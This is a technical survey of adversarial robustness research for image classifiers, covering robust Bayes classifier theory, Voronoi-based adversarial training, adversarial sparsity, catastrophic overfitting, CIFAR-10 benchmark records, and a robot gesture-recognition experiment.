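*A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) gives an example with a larger loss. The inputs lie between −1 and 1. Class 0 lies between −0.25 and 0.25 and makes up 10% of the data, and class 1 fills the rest at three times the density. The classes do not overlap, so 100% clean accuracy is possible. But when ε = 0.125, assigning every input to class 1 gives the lowest possible adversarial risk, 0.10. This classifier has 90% clean accuracy and misclassifies all of class 0.

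Frank also shows that the labels between −0.125 and 0.125 have no effect on this risk. An attack can already move every class-0 input to a point labeled 1, and it can't move any class-1 input into this interval. A classifier that labels the interval correctly therefore has the same adversarial risk but only half as many clean errors. Any other mixture of labels there is also optimal, including one with isolated errors. Frank proved that, in one dimension, an optimal classifier can have very short regions only in intervals like this, where the labels don't affect the risk. Outside them, every optimal classifier matches one in which each region, and each gap between regions, is longer than 2ε.

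### How far the boundary can move

Away from narrow islands, the ideal robust classifier stays close to the Bayes classifier. In one dimension, Frank's condition for a boundary at a, with the label 1 on its right, is

p₁(a + ε) = p₀(a − ε),

where p₁ and p₀ are the densities of the two classes. The Bayes boundary lies where the densities are equal at one point, and the robust boundary lies where they balance at two points 2ε apart. Suppose that near zero p₁(x) is proportional to 1 + x and p₀(x) to 1 − 3x. The Bayes boundary is at 0. The robust boundary satisfies 1 + a + ε = 1 − 3(a − ε), which gives a = ε/2. For ε = 0.01, it has moved by 0.005.

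In higher dimensions, a boundary can bend, break up or leave pieces behind, so a comparison has to cover whole regions. The simplest measure is the share of inputs on which two classifiers disagree. Most results before 2024 used an average measure like this, which can miss isolated errors completely. In the one-dimensional example, suppose a classifier matches the Bayes classifier except that it also assigns label 1 to an interval 0.001 wide, 0.3 away from the true class-1 region. The two disagree on 0.1% of inputs, and this share falls to zero as the interval shrinks to a point.

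The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any point of either set to the nearest point of the other. It remains at least 0.3 however small the island becomes, so a small Hausdorff distance rules out islands far from the true region. It is less sensitive to holes, since a hole 0.001 wide deep inside the class-1 region produces a distance of only 0.0005. Morris and Murray ruled out such holes by applying their argument a second time with the classes swapped. The boundary of the robust classifier must then lie within a narrow band around the Bayes boundary, and every input outside the band gets its Bayes label.

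Morris and Murray's proof relies on how much volume an isolated error puts at risk. Suppose class 0 clearly outnumbers class 1 throughout a ball, but the classifier labels a point near the centre 1. That point puts a volume of order ε^d at risk. They showed, by cutting away a series of shells, that an optimal classifier can have at most a volume of order ε^(d+1) at risk there. Once ε is small enough, this limit is less than the volume the stray point puts at risk, so an optimal classifier cannot have such a point.

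The 2024 result bounded the Hausdorff distance by a constant times ε^(1/(d+2)), which is very weak in high dimensions. If the constant is 1, getting the distance down to 0.1 requires ε = 0.0001 in two dimensions and ε = 10⁻⁷⁸⁶ for a 784-pixel digit image. Morris and Murray expected the true rate to be close to ε. The 2026 paper proved this for smooth Bayes boundaries. If the boundary has corners, the distance is at most of order √ε, and in both cases the exponent doesn't depend on the dimension.

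The improvement comes from a more careful comparison. Let D be the distance from the true class-1 region to the farthest stray piece of label 1. Morris and colleagues cut out a ball of radius about D/2 around that piece and give it the label 0. The gap between the class densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the true boundary, so the change saves about cD per unit of volume, for some constant c. It also creates a new edge, which exposes class-1 inputs to attack and costs about Cdε/D per unit of volume, for another constant C. No change can improve an optimal classifier, so the saving cannot exceed the cost:

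cD ≤ Cdε/D, which gives D ≤ √(Cdε/c).

If the true boundary is smooth, a ball of fixed size fits beside it. The cost per unit of volume is then only about Cdε, and D is at most of order dε.

A right-angled corner shows why √ε is the likely limit when there are corners. Rounding off the tip to a radius r shortens the boundary, which lowers the loss by an amount proportional to εr, but it also mislabels the tip, which raises the loss by an amount proportional to r³. The two balance when r is proportional to √ε, so cutting ε to a hundredth shrinks the rounded part only to a tenth. The ideal robust classifier therefore removes sharp tips for the same reason it removes narrow islands.

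These bounds describe what happens as ε becomes small for a fixed distribution, and their constants matter a great deal at the radii used in practice. In the smooth case, the constant is proportional to the number of dimensions. If every other factor equals 1, the bound for a 784-pixel image at ε = 0.01 is 7.84, which is uninformative because no two images with pixel values between 0 and 1 are more than 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would require an ε of about 0.00013, a thirtieth of one brightness step. The constant also depends on the distribution, so the theorem is consistent with the loss of the island between 0.30 and 0.33, which returns once ε falls below 0.0075.

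The theorem assumes that both densities are continuous, that every possible input has some chance of occurring, and that the gap between the densities grows steadily away from the true boundary. Photographs probably violate the second assumption, since most combinations of pixel values never occur. An isolated region of error that lies more than ε from any real photograph does not raise the risk.

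The classifier's unlimited flexibility also matters. Morris and colleagues contrast their result with Nakkiran's for linear classifiers, which can draw only flat boundaries. On a particular task, a linear classifier's robust risk plus some power of its standard risk is always at least 1, so a linear classifier with few clean errors fails under almost every attack. Nakkiran attributed this to the classifiers' simplicity. The 2026 theorem supports that explanation because it shows that a flexible enough classifier can minimise the adversarial risk and stay close to the Bayes classifier. It does not guarantee that training a neural network will find such a classifier.

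### How much data the result needs

Morris and colleagues also proved a version for a finite sample. The risk then counts training examples instead of probability mass, and the same distance bounds hold with high probability if the number of examples n is at least of order

ε^(−Cd),

with C between 3/2 and 3. A rough version of this requirement follows from counting. To place the boundary to within ε, the sample needs examples in every ball of radius ε, and the number of balls needed to fill a region grows like (1/ε)^d. The proof needs a finer sample than that for technical reasons. The following table uses ε = 0.1 and leaves out constants and logarithms.

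| Dimensions | One example per ball (C = 1) | Boundary with corners (C = 3/2) | Smooth boundary (C about 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 32,000 | 1 million |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁰ |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 10¹⁵⁰ | 10²⁰⁰ |
| 784 | 10⁷⁸⁴ | 10¹¹⁷⁶ | 10¹⁵⁶⁸ |

The smooth case needs more data because its conclusion is sharper. MNIST has only 60,000 training images, which is too few even for the most optimistic column, and a better proof would not change that.

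The finite-data theorem is also limited because it treats a classifier as a choice of labels for the sampled points only. In effect, it covers attacks that move one sampled point to another within ε, but not the labels of the points between them. This hardly matters when the sample is dense enough that every ball contains sampled points, but with a realistic sample, most of the space lies between the sampled points.

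The requirements for real data may be lower than the table implies, because real data tend to vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. The theorem does not account for this because it assumes that the data fill a region of full dimension.

### Balls around examples and the space between them

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, start from the opposite assumption. In their model, each class lies on a k-dimensional surface in a space with many more dimensions. A robust classifier must be right throughout a tube around the surface, which contains every point within ε of it. They model adversarial training as a learner that is correct inside a ball around each training example and can give any answer elsewhere. They compare it with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example.

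Their main example has two flat, parallel surfaces 2 units apart, one for each class. The best boundary runs midway between them, so the balls can have a radius of at most 1. Take a point at height ε above the first surface, and let δ be the distance along the surface from the spot below it to the nearest training example. By Pythagoras, the point is √(ε² + δ²) from that example. The ball-based learner is sure to be right only if this distance is at most 1, so

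δ ≤ √(1 − ε²).

The nearest-neighbour classifier needs the example to be closer than any example on the other surface, which is at least 2 − ε away. This gives

δ ≤ 2√(1 − ε).

For ε = 0.5, the limits are 0.87 and 1.41, so the nearest-neighbour classifier works with examples up to 1.63 times as far apart in each of the k directions. The ball-based learner therefore needs about 2.7 times as many examples when k = 2, 135 times as many when k = 10, and 45 billion times as many when k = 50. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that the ratio of examples needed is at least 2^(k/2) for every ε up to 1.

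The balls are inefficient because they cover so little of the tube. For a two-dimensional surface with n examples in a d-dimensional space, their share of the tube's volume is at most

(2π/d) · n ε² / (area of the surface).

With one example per unit of area and ε = 1, that is at most 52% in 12 dimensions and 0.2% in 3,072. Adding dimensions makes the tube larger in directions the examples do not cover.

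The proof allows the learner to behave arbitrarily outside the balls, which a real network does not do. In *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019) trained small networks on two such planes, with the training examples on a grid and the test points at the centres of its squares, exactly 1 unit from the nearest examples. Any step off the plane from a test point therefore leaves every ball of radius 1. After ordinary adversarial training, accuracy averaged over the tested attack sizes was still 94% when the space had 10 dimensions more than the planes, and 87% when it had 500 more. In the larger space, the balls covered less than 1% of the tube. The networks evidently labelled points correctly well beyond the balls, so the exponential gap describes what ball-based training guarantees, not how it usually performs. A much denser sample did not notably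 improve the results in the larger space, which suggests that a shortage of examples was not the only problem.

### Replacing the balls with Voronoi cells

Their alternative keeps the min-max objective but searches for the worst input in a different set. The Voronoi cell of a training example contains every input that is closer to it than to any other training example. The new objective is

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over z in the Voronoi cell of xᵢ of ℓ(yᵢ, f_θ(z)) ].

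Together the cells cover every possible input. Cells of different classes do not overlap, whereas large balls can, which would give the same point two labels. Cells also don't require choosing a radius, because their width depends on how far away the other class is. When the examples are dense along a surface, the cells stretch away from it, in the directions that balls cover badly.

Finding the exact worst input in a cell would mean checking all the other training examples at each step. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell instead check only the 10 examples from each other class that are nearest to the training example. Their program moves the input along the gradient and stops before a step that would bring it closer to one of these neighbors than to the training example. Examples of the same class impose no limit, since crossing into their cells does not change the label.

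On the planes, Voronoi training raised average accuracy from 94% to 99% in the smaller space and from 87% to 92% in the larger one. On MNIST, the Voronoi network matched the one by Mądry and colleagues up to ε = 0.3, the radius they had trained theirs for. At 0.4, it kept 76.3% accuracy, against 2.6% for the older network. Part of this gap is due to the older network's smaller training radius. When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained a network for longer on balls of radius 0.4, its average accuracy over all attack sizes rose from 67% to 76%, compared with 81% for Voronoi training. On CIFAR-10, Voronoi training and ball-based training tied at 29%, and the Voronoi network was less accurate on clean images. All these figures come from FGSM and an iterated version of it, so stronger attacks could lower them.

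Voronoi cells remove the gaps between balls, but the labels still come from the training examples. An input from a region with no examples gets the label of the closest example. If that label is wrong for the input, training reinforces the error.

### Errors that no example can reach

With unlimited data spread over every possible input, adversarial training penalizes every error. A wide error already adds substantially to standard risk, so the ideal classifier would avoid it with or without adversarial training, unless the alternative exposes even more data to attack. An isolated error adds nothing to standard risk and is penalized only because it falls within the balls around nearby data points. In this ideal setting, adversarial training therefore mainly removes small errors, but it sacrifices narrow exceptions and sharp corners to do so.

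With a finite training set, the penalty for an error depends on where it lies. Suppose ten examples, all of class 0, lie on the line from 0 to 1, at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. With ε = 0.01, their balls cover a fifth of the line. An isolated error inside a ball makes one example in ten vulnerable, while one anywhere else has no effect. At a random position, an isolated error therefore makes an average fraction of 0.02 of the examples vulnerable, the same as with unlimited data. An error almost 0.08 wide can also fit between two neighbouring balls without making any example vulnerable.

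If all ten examples come from the left half of the line, the classifier can be wrong on the whole right half without raising the adversarial objective, except within the 0.01 or less that a ball might reach. In general, an error more than ε from every training example adds nothing to that objective, whether it covers one point or half of all possible inputs. Such errors add nothing to the standard training objective either, so adversarial training neither creates nor removes the lack of evidence far from the training examples.

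A larger radius brings more of the region into the objective, but the labels still come from the centres of the balls. To reach an input 0.3 away from the nearest example, ε has to be at least 0.3. At ε = 0.3, on evenly spread data, the ideal classifier misclassifies every true exception shorter than 1.2, which is longer than the whole line.

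## CIFAR-10 images: how many errors adversarial training leaves around each image

Real networks do not minimise the adversarial loss exactly, so some errors remain even inside the balls around training examples, and more remain around new images. Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, where the usual test can change each of an image's 3,072 colour values by up to 8 steps out of 255.

For each image, robust accuracy records only whether an attack finds an error in the ball. *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?* (Olivier and Raj, 2023) describes a hypothetical defence that removes 99% of the harmful perturbations around every image. An attacker can still use the remaining 1%, so robust accuracy is zero, the same as with no defence. A defence that removed every error around half of the images and none around the rest would score 50%, although it might remove far fewer errors in total.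 The adversarial training loss has the same limitation, because it depends only on the worst input in each ball.

### Adversarial sparsity

Olivier and Raj therefore measure how much of the ball an attacker has to search before finding an error. If errors are plentiful, the attacker only has to search a small part of the ball. They call the average size of that part adversarial sparsity, so a higher value means fewer errors.

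They consider only perturbations that use the whole budget, as those from strong attacks nearly always do. In the ℓ∞ norm, these are the corners of the box, where every colour value has moved up or down by exactly ε. With n = 3,072 values, there are 2³⁰⁷² corners. The procedure for one image is:

1. Pick a random corner u and a random order for the n colour values.
2. Let the attack choose the direction of change for the first m values in that order, and fix the others as they are in u.
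3. Run PGD, resetting the fixed values after each step.
4. Find the smallest m at which the attack succeeds, by binary search.
5. Repeat this for 100 random corners and average the results.

In the ℓ₂ norm, the perturbations that use the whole budget form a sphere of radius ε. The procedure picks a random direction u and allows only perturbations within an angle α of it. Sparsity is the smallest α at which the procedure finds an error, averaged over 100 directions and given in radians. A value near zero means that almost every direction has an error close to it. If the sphere had only one error, the average would be about 1.57, or 90 degrees.

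PGD can miss an error in the part it searches, so the measured sparsity can be higher than the true sparsity, but it can be lower only because of sampling error.

### From sparsity to a number of errors

Suppose that k corners of the box are errors, and that they are scattered evenly at random. Freeing m values gives the attack 2^m corners to choose from, a share 2^(m−n) of the total. The probability that none of the k errors is among them is

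(1 − 2^(m−n))^k.

The expected sparsity is the sum of these probabilities over all m. They are close to 1 while the searched part is too small to contain an error, and drop to almost 0 around the point where it contains one error on average, which is where 2^(m−n) · k = 1. The sum is therefore approximately

sparsity ≈ n − log₂ k.

Olivier and Raj prove that the expected value lies between (n − log₂ k)/4 and n − log₂ k + 1.6. Halving the number of errors adds 1 to the sparsity, and the hypothetical defence that removes 99% of them would add only 6.6.

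They applied the measure to a ResNet-18, a common image network, before and after training with ten-step PGD. The last two rows of the table below show the share of harmful corners calculated from the measured sparsity, first with the formula and then under a different assumption, which is explained after the table.

| | Standard training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 88% | 81% |
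| Robust accuracy | 0% | 47% |
| Sparsity on vulnerable images | 56.8 | 277 |
| Harmful share of corners if errors are evenly scattered | 8 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁸⁴ |
| Harmful share of corners if the boundary is flat | 18% | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |

By the formula, PGD training removed all but about one in 10⁶⁶ of the errors around a vulnerable image. About 10⁸⁴¹ errors would remain because the box has so many corners. The averages before and after training cover different images, since the second leaves out images that training made robust.

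These counts depend on the assumption that errors are evenly scattered. In a counterexample from Olivier and Raj, every perturbation that brightens the bottom-left pixel is harmful. Half of all corners are then errors, so the formula gives a sparsity of about 1. Half of the random corners have a sparsity of zero, but for the others the attack succeeds only when the random order reaches that pixel's value, which takes about 1,536 steps on average. The true sparsity is therefore about 768, far higher than that of the PGD-trained network, even though half of all corners are harmful.

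The counts are also very different if the decision boundary is flat. Suppose that every colour value has the same influence on the score. In a random corner, about half of the values have moved in the harmful direction, with a standard deviation of 28 values. An attack that is free to change m values can move about m/2 more of them in that direction. The PGD-trained network's sparsity of 277 therefore means that an error needs about 138 more harmful changes than a typical corner has. This is five standard deviations, so about three random corners in ten million are errors. For the standard network, the boundary is just under one standard deviation away, and 18% of corners are errors. PGD training would then have left about one in 600,000 of the standard network's errors, rather than one in 10⁶⁶.

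The flat picture is probably more accurate for standard networks. Sutton and colleagues often found errors with only 2,000 random perturbations per image, although these were up to ten times as long as the smallest successful attack. If only one perturbation in 10¹⁷ were harmful, 2,000 tries would almost never find one. The rise in sparsity from 56.8 to 277 is therefore good evidence that PGD training made errors much harder to find, but it does not reliably measure how many there are.

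Networks that all have zero robust accuracy can still differ in sparsity. Standard training with RICAP, which combines cropped pieces of several images into one training picture, raised sparsity from 56.8 to 105. Compressing each image as a JPEG before classification raised it to 80.9. Feature squeezing, another preprocessing method, barely changed it, at 60.1. RICAP and JPEG compression therefore remove some errors, but not enough to raise robust accuracy above zero.

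### Why more robust networks can have lower sparsity

Among adversarially trained networks, those with higher robust accuracy often had lower sparsity. The PGD-trained ResNet-18 had 47% robust accuracy and a sparsity of 277, while a much larger network, trained with a later method, had 66% robust accuracy and a sparsity of 202. Olivier and Raj average sparsity only over images that are still vulnerable, so the lower sparsity does not mean that the larger network had more errors around each image.

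Olivier and Raj suggest that the average sparsity fell because later methods made the easiest images fully robust. Those images had the fewest errors to begin with, and the average covers only images that are still vulnerable. Suppose that five vulnerable images have sparsities of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500, with an average of 300. If a better network removes every error around the last two and changes nothing else, the average over the remaining three falls to 200.

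By a rough calculation, if the larger network had only made more images robust, without affecting the rest, the newly robust images would need an average sparsity of about 414 on the ResNet-18. That is plausible, because sparsity varies widely between images. Olivier and Raj also found that an image's sparsity on a standard network helps predict whether an adversarially trained network will classify it correctly. A stricter test would compare the two networks on the same vulnerable images.

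If the average included robust images, each with the maximum sparsity of 3,072, it would be about 1,600 for the ResNet-18 and about 2,090 for the larger network. The larger network would then rank higher, as it does on robust accuracy, but mostly because the robust images would dominate the average.

### Number and size of the error regions

A given sparsity can come from many small error regions or from fewer large ones. In the ℓ₂ norm, suppose that the errors form round patches on the sphere, each with an angular radius β. The search succeeds as soon as it reaches the edge of a patch, so the sparsity is up to β lower than it would be if each patch were a single point at its centre. If errors are evenly scattered, the PGD-trained ResNet-18's ℓ₂ sparsity of 0.553 is consistent with either roughly 10⁸⁶⁰ isolated points or roughly 10⁶⁷⁰ patches with a radius of 0.1.

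Olivier and Raj assume that the networks they compare have patches of similar size, and suggest measuring patch size as a next step. Without that measurement, we cannot tell from sparsity whether adversarial training leaves transient errors or wider ones, because a rise in sparsity could mean fewer patches, smaller patches, or both.

### Tolerating a small share of harmful perturbations

A designer may choose to accept errors if only a tiny share of perturbations causes them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) presents this approach as probabilistically robust learning, which requires the network to be right on all but a share ρ of random perturbations. Setting ρ close to zero approaches the worst-case requirement, and raising it moves the objective towards average performance.

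Training can't directly minimise the number of images that fail this test, because that number has no useful gradient. Instead, it minimises the average of the highest losses for each image, which means the five highest when ρ = 0.05 and there are 100 random perturbations. A single sampled perturbation with a very high loss still affects this average, but an error that covers one millionth of the ball will almost never be sampled.

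In the flat-boundary example above, with ρ = 0.05, the standard network fails the test because 18% of corners are harmful. The PGD-trained network passes easily, although a gradient attack still finds an error. This test makes sense if the perturbations are random, such as sensor noise, but passing it offers little protection against an attacker, who will look for the rare harmful perturbation. Olivier and Raj cite Robey and colleagues' finding that robustness to random perturbations and robustness to attacks are largely uncorrelated. Sparsity is closer to robustness to attacks, because it restricts where an attacker may search but still lets the attacker look for the worst perturbation there.

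### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training can also create errors inside the balls it trains on. Ten steps of PGD need ten extra gradient computations for every batch, so many researchers save time by training on a single FGSM step. With this shortcut, robust accuracy can suddenly collapse partway through training. Wong, Rice and Kolter named this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free* (2020). In their experiments, accuracy under PGD dropped to 0% even on the training images. Whether this happened depended on details such as the step size, the starting point of the attack, the learning rate schedule and the number of epochs (passes through the training data).

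In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), a network trained with FGSM at radius 8 collapsed around epoch 13. Its accuracy under PGD fell, but its accuracy under FGSM jumped on both training and test images, so the network had not simply lost its resistance to attacks. The cause is not specific to FGSM, because the paper reports a similar collapse with a different single-step attack.

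Robust accuracy depends heavily on the size of the ball. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) gives the following robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Each network was tested at the radius used to train it.

| Radius (steps of 1/255) | Plain FGSM | FGSM from a random start | FGSM with larger noise |
|---|---|---|---|
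| 2 | 74.7% | 71.5% | 73.1% |
| 4 | 61.6% | 54.9% | 59.8% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 35.8% | 41.7% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.5% |

At radius 8, the plain FGSM network still classified 84.9% of clean images correctly, more than either of the other two networks. A developer who checked only clean accuracy and accuracy under the training attack would have concluded that it was the best of the three.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, located the errors by testing a collapsed network, trained on FGSM steps of length 8, with steps of different lengths. Accuracy was high at length 6 but dropped sharply at length 2. This happens because a full FGSM step always lands at the edge of the ball. The network can lower its training loss by giving the right answer there and at the clean image, while a region of wrong answers forms between them.

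These errors look isolated along the FGSM direction because the network is right on both sides of them. This gives some support to Lechner and colleagues' claim that adversarial training causes transient errors. But the min-max objective penalises an error anywhere in the ball, so the cause is the single-step approximation, which checks only one point. The test also covers only one direction, so it does not show how wide the errors are in the other 3,071 dimensions.

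The sparsity measurements showed a milder effect of the same kind. Olivier and Raj tested an adversarially trained ResNet-18 at many ℓ₂ radii and found a small peak in sparsity at the training radius of 0.5, meaning the network was slightly more vulnerable to somewhat smaller perturbations than to those at the training radius. They suggest that, for some images, training had removed errors from the surface of the ball but not from its interior.

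### How the collapse happens

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM and saw its accuracy under ten-step PGD fall from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. Pan repeated the training, saving the weights far more often, and found that most of the drop took place within 75 batches. Between two saved versions 100 batches apart, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

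Over the same 100 batches, the cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. The single step no longer found high-loss inputs, so the network was in effect training on clean images. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes an early sign of this problem. Before the collapse, a few training attacks already lower the loss they are supposed to raise.

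Pan also explained why training does not repair the damage. A running average of the weights, which changes much more slowly than the weights themselves, stayed robust throughout the collapse. Pan measured the network at points along the straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but robust accuracy fell by between 69% and 77% of its starting value. Because the loss hardly changes along this line, its gradient barely pushes the weights back.

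During the collapse, about 16% of the initially robust images became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. The correct label for these images tended to have only a small lead over the next one. Images became vulnerable in a similar order in a second training run, which suggests that the order depends partly on the images.

Weak attacks can miss the problem completely. During the collapse, a three-step PGD attack with short steps gave 86% robust accuracy, while the ten-step attack broke the network.

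### Current remedies

Most remedies make the single step less predictable or keep the loss surface smoother. A random starting point in the ball varies where the step lands, and larger noise varies it more, which helps explain the differences in the table above. Other methods add a penalty when the gradient changes direction within the ball, or when an attack lowers the loss. As a simpler safeguard, Wong, Rice and Kolter measured PGD accuracy on a few training images and stopped training when it collapsed.

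Teymourian and colleagues' method, SORA, adjusts the length of the step during training by comparing the gradient at the start of the step with the gradient at its end. Training computes both anyway, so the comparison adds almost no computation. If the two agree, the loss surface is nearly flat in that direction and long steps are safe. Otherwise, SORA shortens the maximum step. It then picks a random length up to that maximum for each colour value, so training covers the inside of the ball as well as its edge. In one run with plain FGSM, a closely related measure of gradient agreement began to fall about 50 batches before the PGD and FGSM accuracies visibly separated. SORA consistently avoided the collapse across the datasets and network designs they tested.

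Pan's remedy is to replace the weights with their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD falls more than 8 points below its best value. This requires a training method that keeps the averaged weights robust, so Pan added penalties that keep the network's outputs on clean and attacked images close together. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets, and none did with them. Average robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45% with the resets, compared with 50.49% for multi-step PGD training with weight averaging, which took about twice as long.

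Four successful runs are weak evidence of reliability, since Pan calculates that they are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The resets also fail with plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too. One collapsed run kept a high PGD accuracy on validation images while its robustness on test images disappeared. Still, the results show that single-step training can match the robustness of multi-step training at radius 8, so using a single step does not inevitably cause errors inside the ball.

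### The best robust accuracy and the remaining failures

The best confirmed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 8 is 73.71%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached it in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) with a large network trained mainly on hundreds of millions of synthetic images. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks this network first. A modified version called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal features, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack cuts this to 73.10%. In *VanillaBench* (2026), Bunzel surveyed the leaderboard's 98 networks for this test and found none newer than 2024.

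Robustness on this scale still lowers clean accuracy. The record network classifies 93.68% of clean images correctly, while the best standard network in Bunzel's survey reaches 99.5%. Part of that gap comes from differences in network design. The robust networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean images than standard networks of the same or similar design.

The record network fails on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Judging by its clean accuracy, it gets about 632 of them wrong without any attack. It classifies the other 1,997 or so correctly but misclassifies at least one point in the ball around each.

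To check whether all these failures were the network's errors, three members of Bartoldson and colleagues' team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions of the 2,629 images. The three researchers were on average 25 percentage points less accurate on these than on the original photographs. The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters recognised the labelled object, or if one person recognised it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid. In 39% of those, the attack had created what looked like an object of another class, and the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. The rest showed no clear object.

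These 727 images count as failures only because the benchmark applies the original label throughout the ball, and at radius 8 that label is not always correct for such small photographs. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) gives similar examples from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, where changes within the same limit make a house look like a road and the sea look like a mountain.

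Without the invalid images, the record network's robust accuracy rises to 79.5%, which leaves 1,902 failures on recognisable pictures. If people would correctly classify every attacked image that the network got right, their accuracy on the full set would be about 90%. This estimate is rough because it relies on three raters from the research team and on attacks designed to fool the network rather than people. But it agrees with a separate forecast, for which Bartoldson and colleagues trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and extrapolated that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching that level with 2024 methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the record network needed.

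In preliminary experiments, Bartoldson and colleagues found that the attacks used in training also produce invalid images. Adversarial training then teaches the network, for example, to label an image "horse" because the original showed a horse, even when people now see something else.

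## A robot's gesture camera: more false commands after training on larger balls

A wrong label on a CIFAR-10 photograph has no further consequences. When a network's labels start and stop a machine, the consequences depend on which label is wrong and how long the error lasts. For their 2021 paper, Lechner and colleagues built a four-wheeled robot that follows a person at a distance of about one metre. The operator switches it on and off with gestures, and a network classifies the camera images as "enable", "disable" or "idle", meaning no command. (A second network steers the active robot from laser readings, and they trained and tested it separately.)

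### The 2021 experiment

The gesture network was a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet. Lechner and colleagues tuned only its last few layers to avoid overfitting, since they had only 1,825 gesture images. They trained three versions with FGSM at radii of 0, 1 and 2 steps out of 255, where radius 0 is standard training. They then ran the robot through seven scenarios with each version and counted false mode changes, in which the robot switched on or off without a command.

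| | Radius 0 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, validation images | 98.4% | 92.8% | 71.9% |
| Accuracy on attacked training images | 99.7% | 52.0% | 32.5% |
| False mode changes: forward and backward | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| With a surgical mask | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Against direct sunlight | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Staying idle | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Summoning out of a garage | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Artificial light, idle | 0 | 0 | 3 |
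| Artificial light, following | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total false mode changes | 2 | 2 | 18 |

The increase at radius 2 is too large to attribute to chance. If two networks had the same underlying rate of false mode changes, 20 events would split at least as unevenly as 2 and 18 only about once in 2,500 trials. This calculation assumes the events were independent and compares only one trained network of each kind. At radius 1, the robot did as well as with standard training, although the network misclassified 7.2% of validation images, compared with 1.6% after standard training.

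The standard network had the weakness that adversarial training is meant to remove. Lechner and colleagues found an image change of at most two steps per pixel value, too small for people to see, that made the network classify a stop command as an activation command. But nobody attacked the robot in the seven scenarios, so the radius-2 network's extra errors all occurred on ordinary camera images.

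### Were the errors transient?

At radius 2, errors occurred in every scenario. Lechner and colleagues took this even spread as evidence that adversarial training had caused transient errors.

The counts are compatible with an even spread. If 18 events fell at random on seven equally likely scenarios, the counts would be at least this uneven about 40% of the time. However, 18 events are too few to rule out large differences. If four scenarios had three times the error rate of the other three, a standard chi-squared test would miss the difference about three times out of four.

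A perfectly even spread of errors across the seven scenarios would still not show that they were transient. A scenario is a task, such as driving out of a garage, and the same kind of image can turn up in several tasks. If the network misread every half-raised arm, the error would cover a wide region of inputs and could still appear in all seven scenarios. An error that was systematic in the strict sense would be spread the most evenly. Finding out whether an error is isolated requires testing nearby inputs, for instance by adding noise to the misread image, as Tabacof and Valle did with their adversarial images. Lechner and colleagues did not do this for any of the 18 errors.

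The counts also don't show how long an error lasted, because they include only errors that changed the robot's mode. If the network wrongly outputs "enable" while the robot is idle, the robot starts, and this counts as one error whether the network does it for one image or for fifty in a row. The counts also exclude missed commands.

For these reasons, most wrong labels probably went uncounted. The radius-2 network misclassified 28% of the validation images. At that rate, one minute at five images per second would contain about 84 wrong labels, compared with 18 false mode changes in all seven scenarios together.

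### A network that had not fitted its balls

The accuracy on attacked training images raises a more basic problem. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner and colleagues' follow-up to the 2021 paper, describes a set of 2,029 gesture images, 90% of them for training. That 90% is about 1,826 images, and the 2021 paper had 1,825, so the two sets are probably the same. The correct label is "idle" for 905 of the 2,029 images, or 44.6%.

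A network that always answered "idle" would therefore score about 45% on the attacked training images, since no perturbation can change a constant answer. The radius-2 network scored 32.5%, so its training failed by its own standard, leaving many errors inside the balls that the objective covers. The 2021 theory of how such training causes errors assumes that the worst loss in each training set is low, so it does not apply to this network.

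The frozen layers are a likely cause. They came from ordinary ImageNet training, which doesn't stop a small change in the pixels from growing as it passes through the network. The last few layers then had to classify badly distorted features.

### The retest with all layers trained

In the follow-up, Lechner and colleagues trained every layer of three sizes of ResNet and three vision transformers, which cut an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and process them as a sequence. The largest transformer, ViT-Large, has 304 million weights, compared with 24 million for ResNet50. They trained each network five times at each of several radii up to 8.

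They measured robust accuracy by attacking the validation images with iterated FGSM at radius 8. They measured clean accuracy on 459 newly recorded test images that resemble what the robot sees in use.

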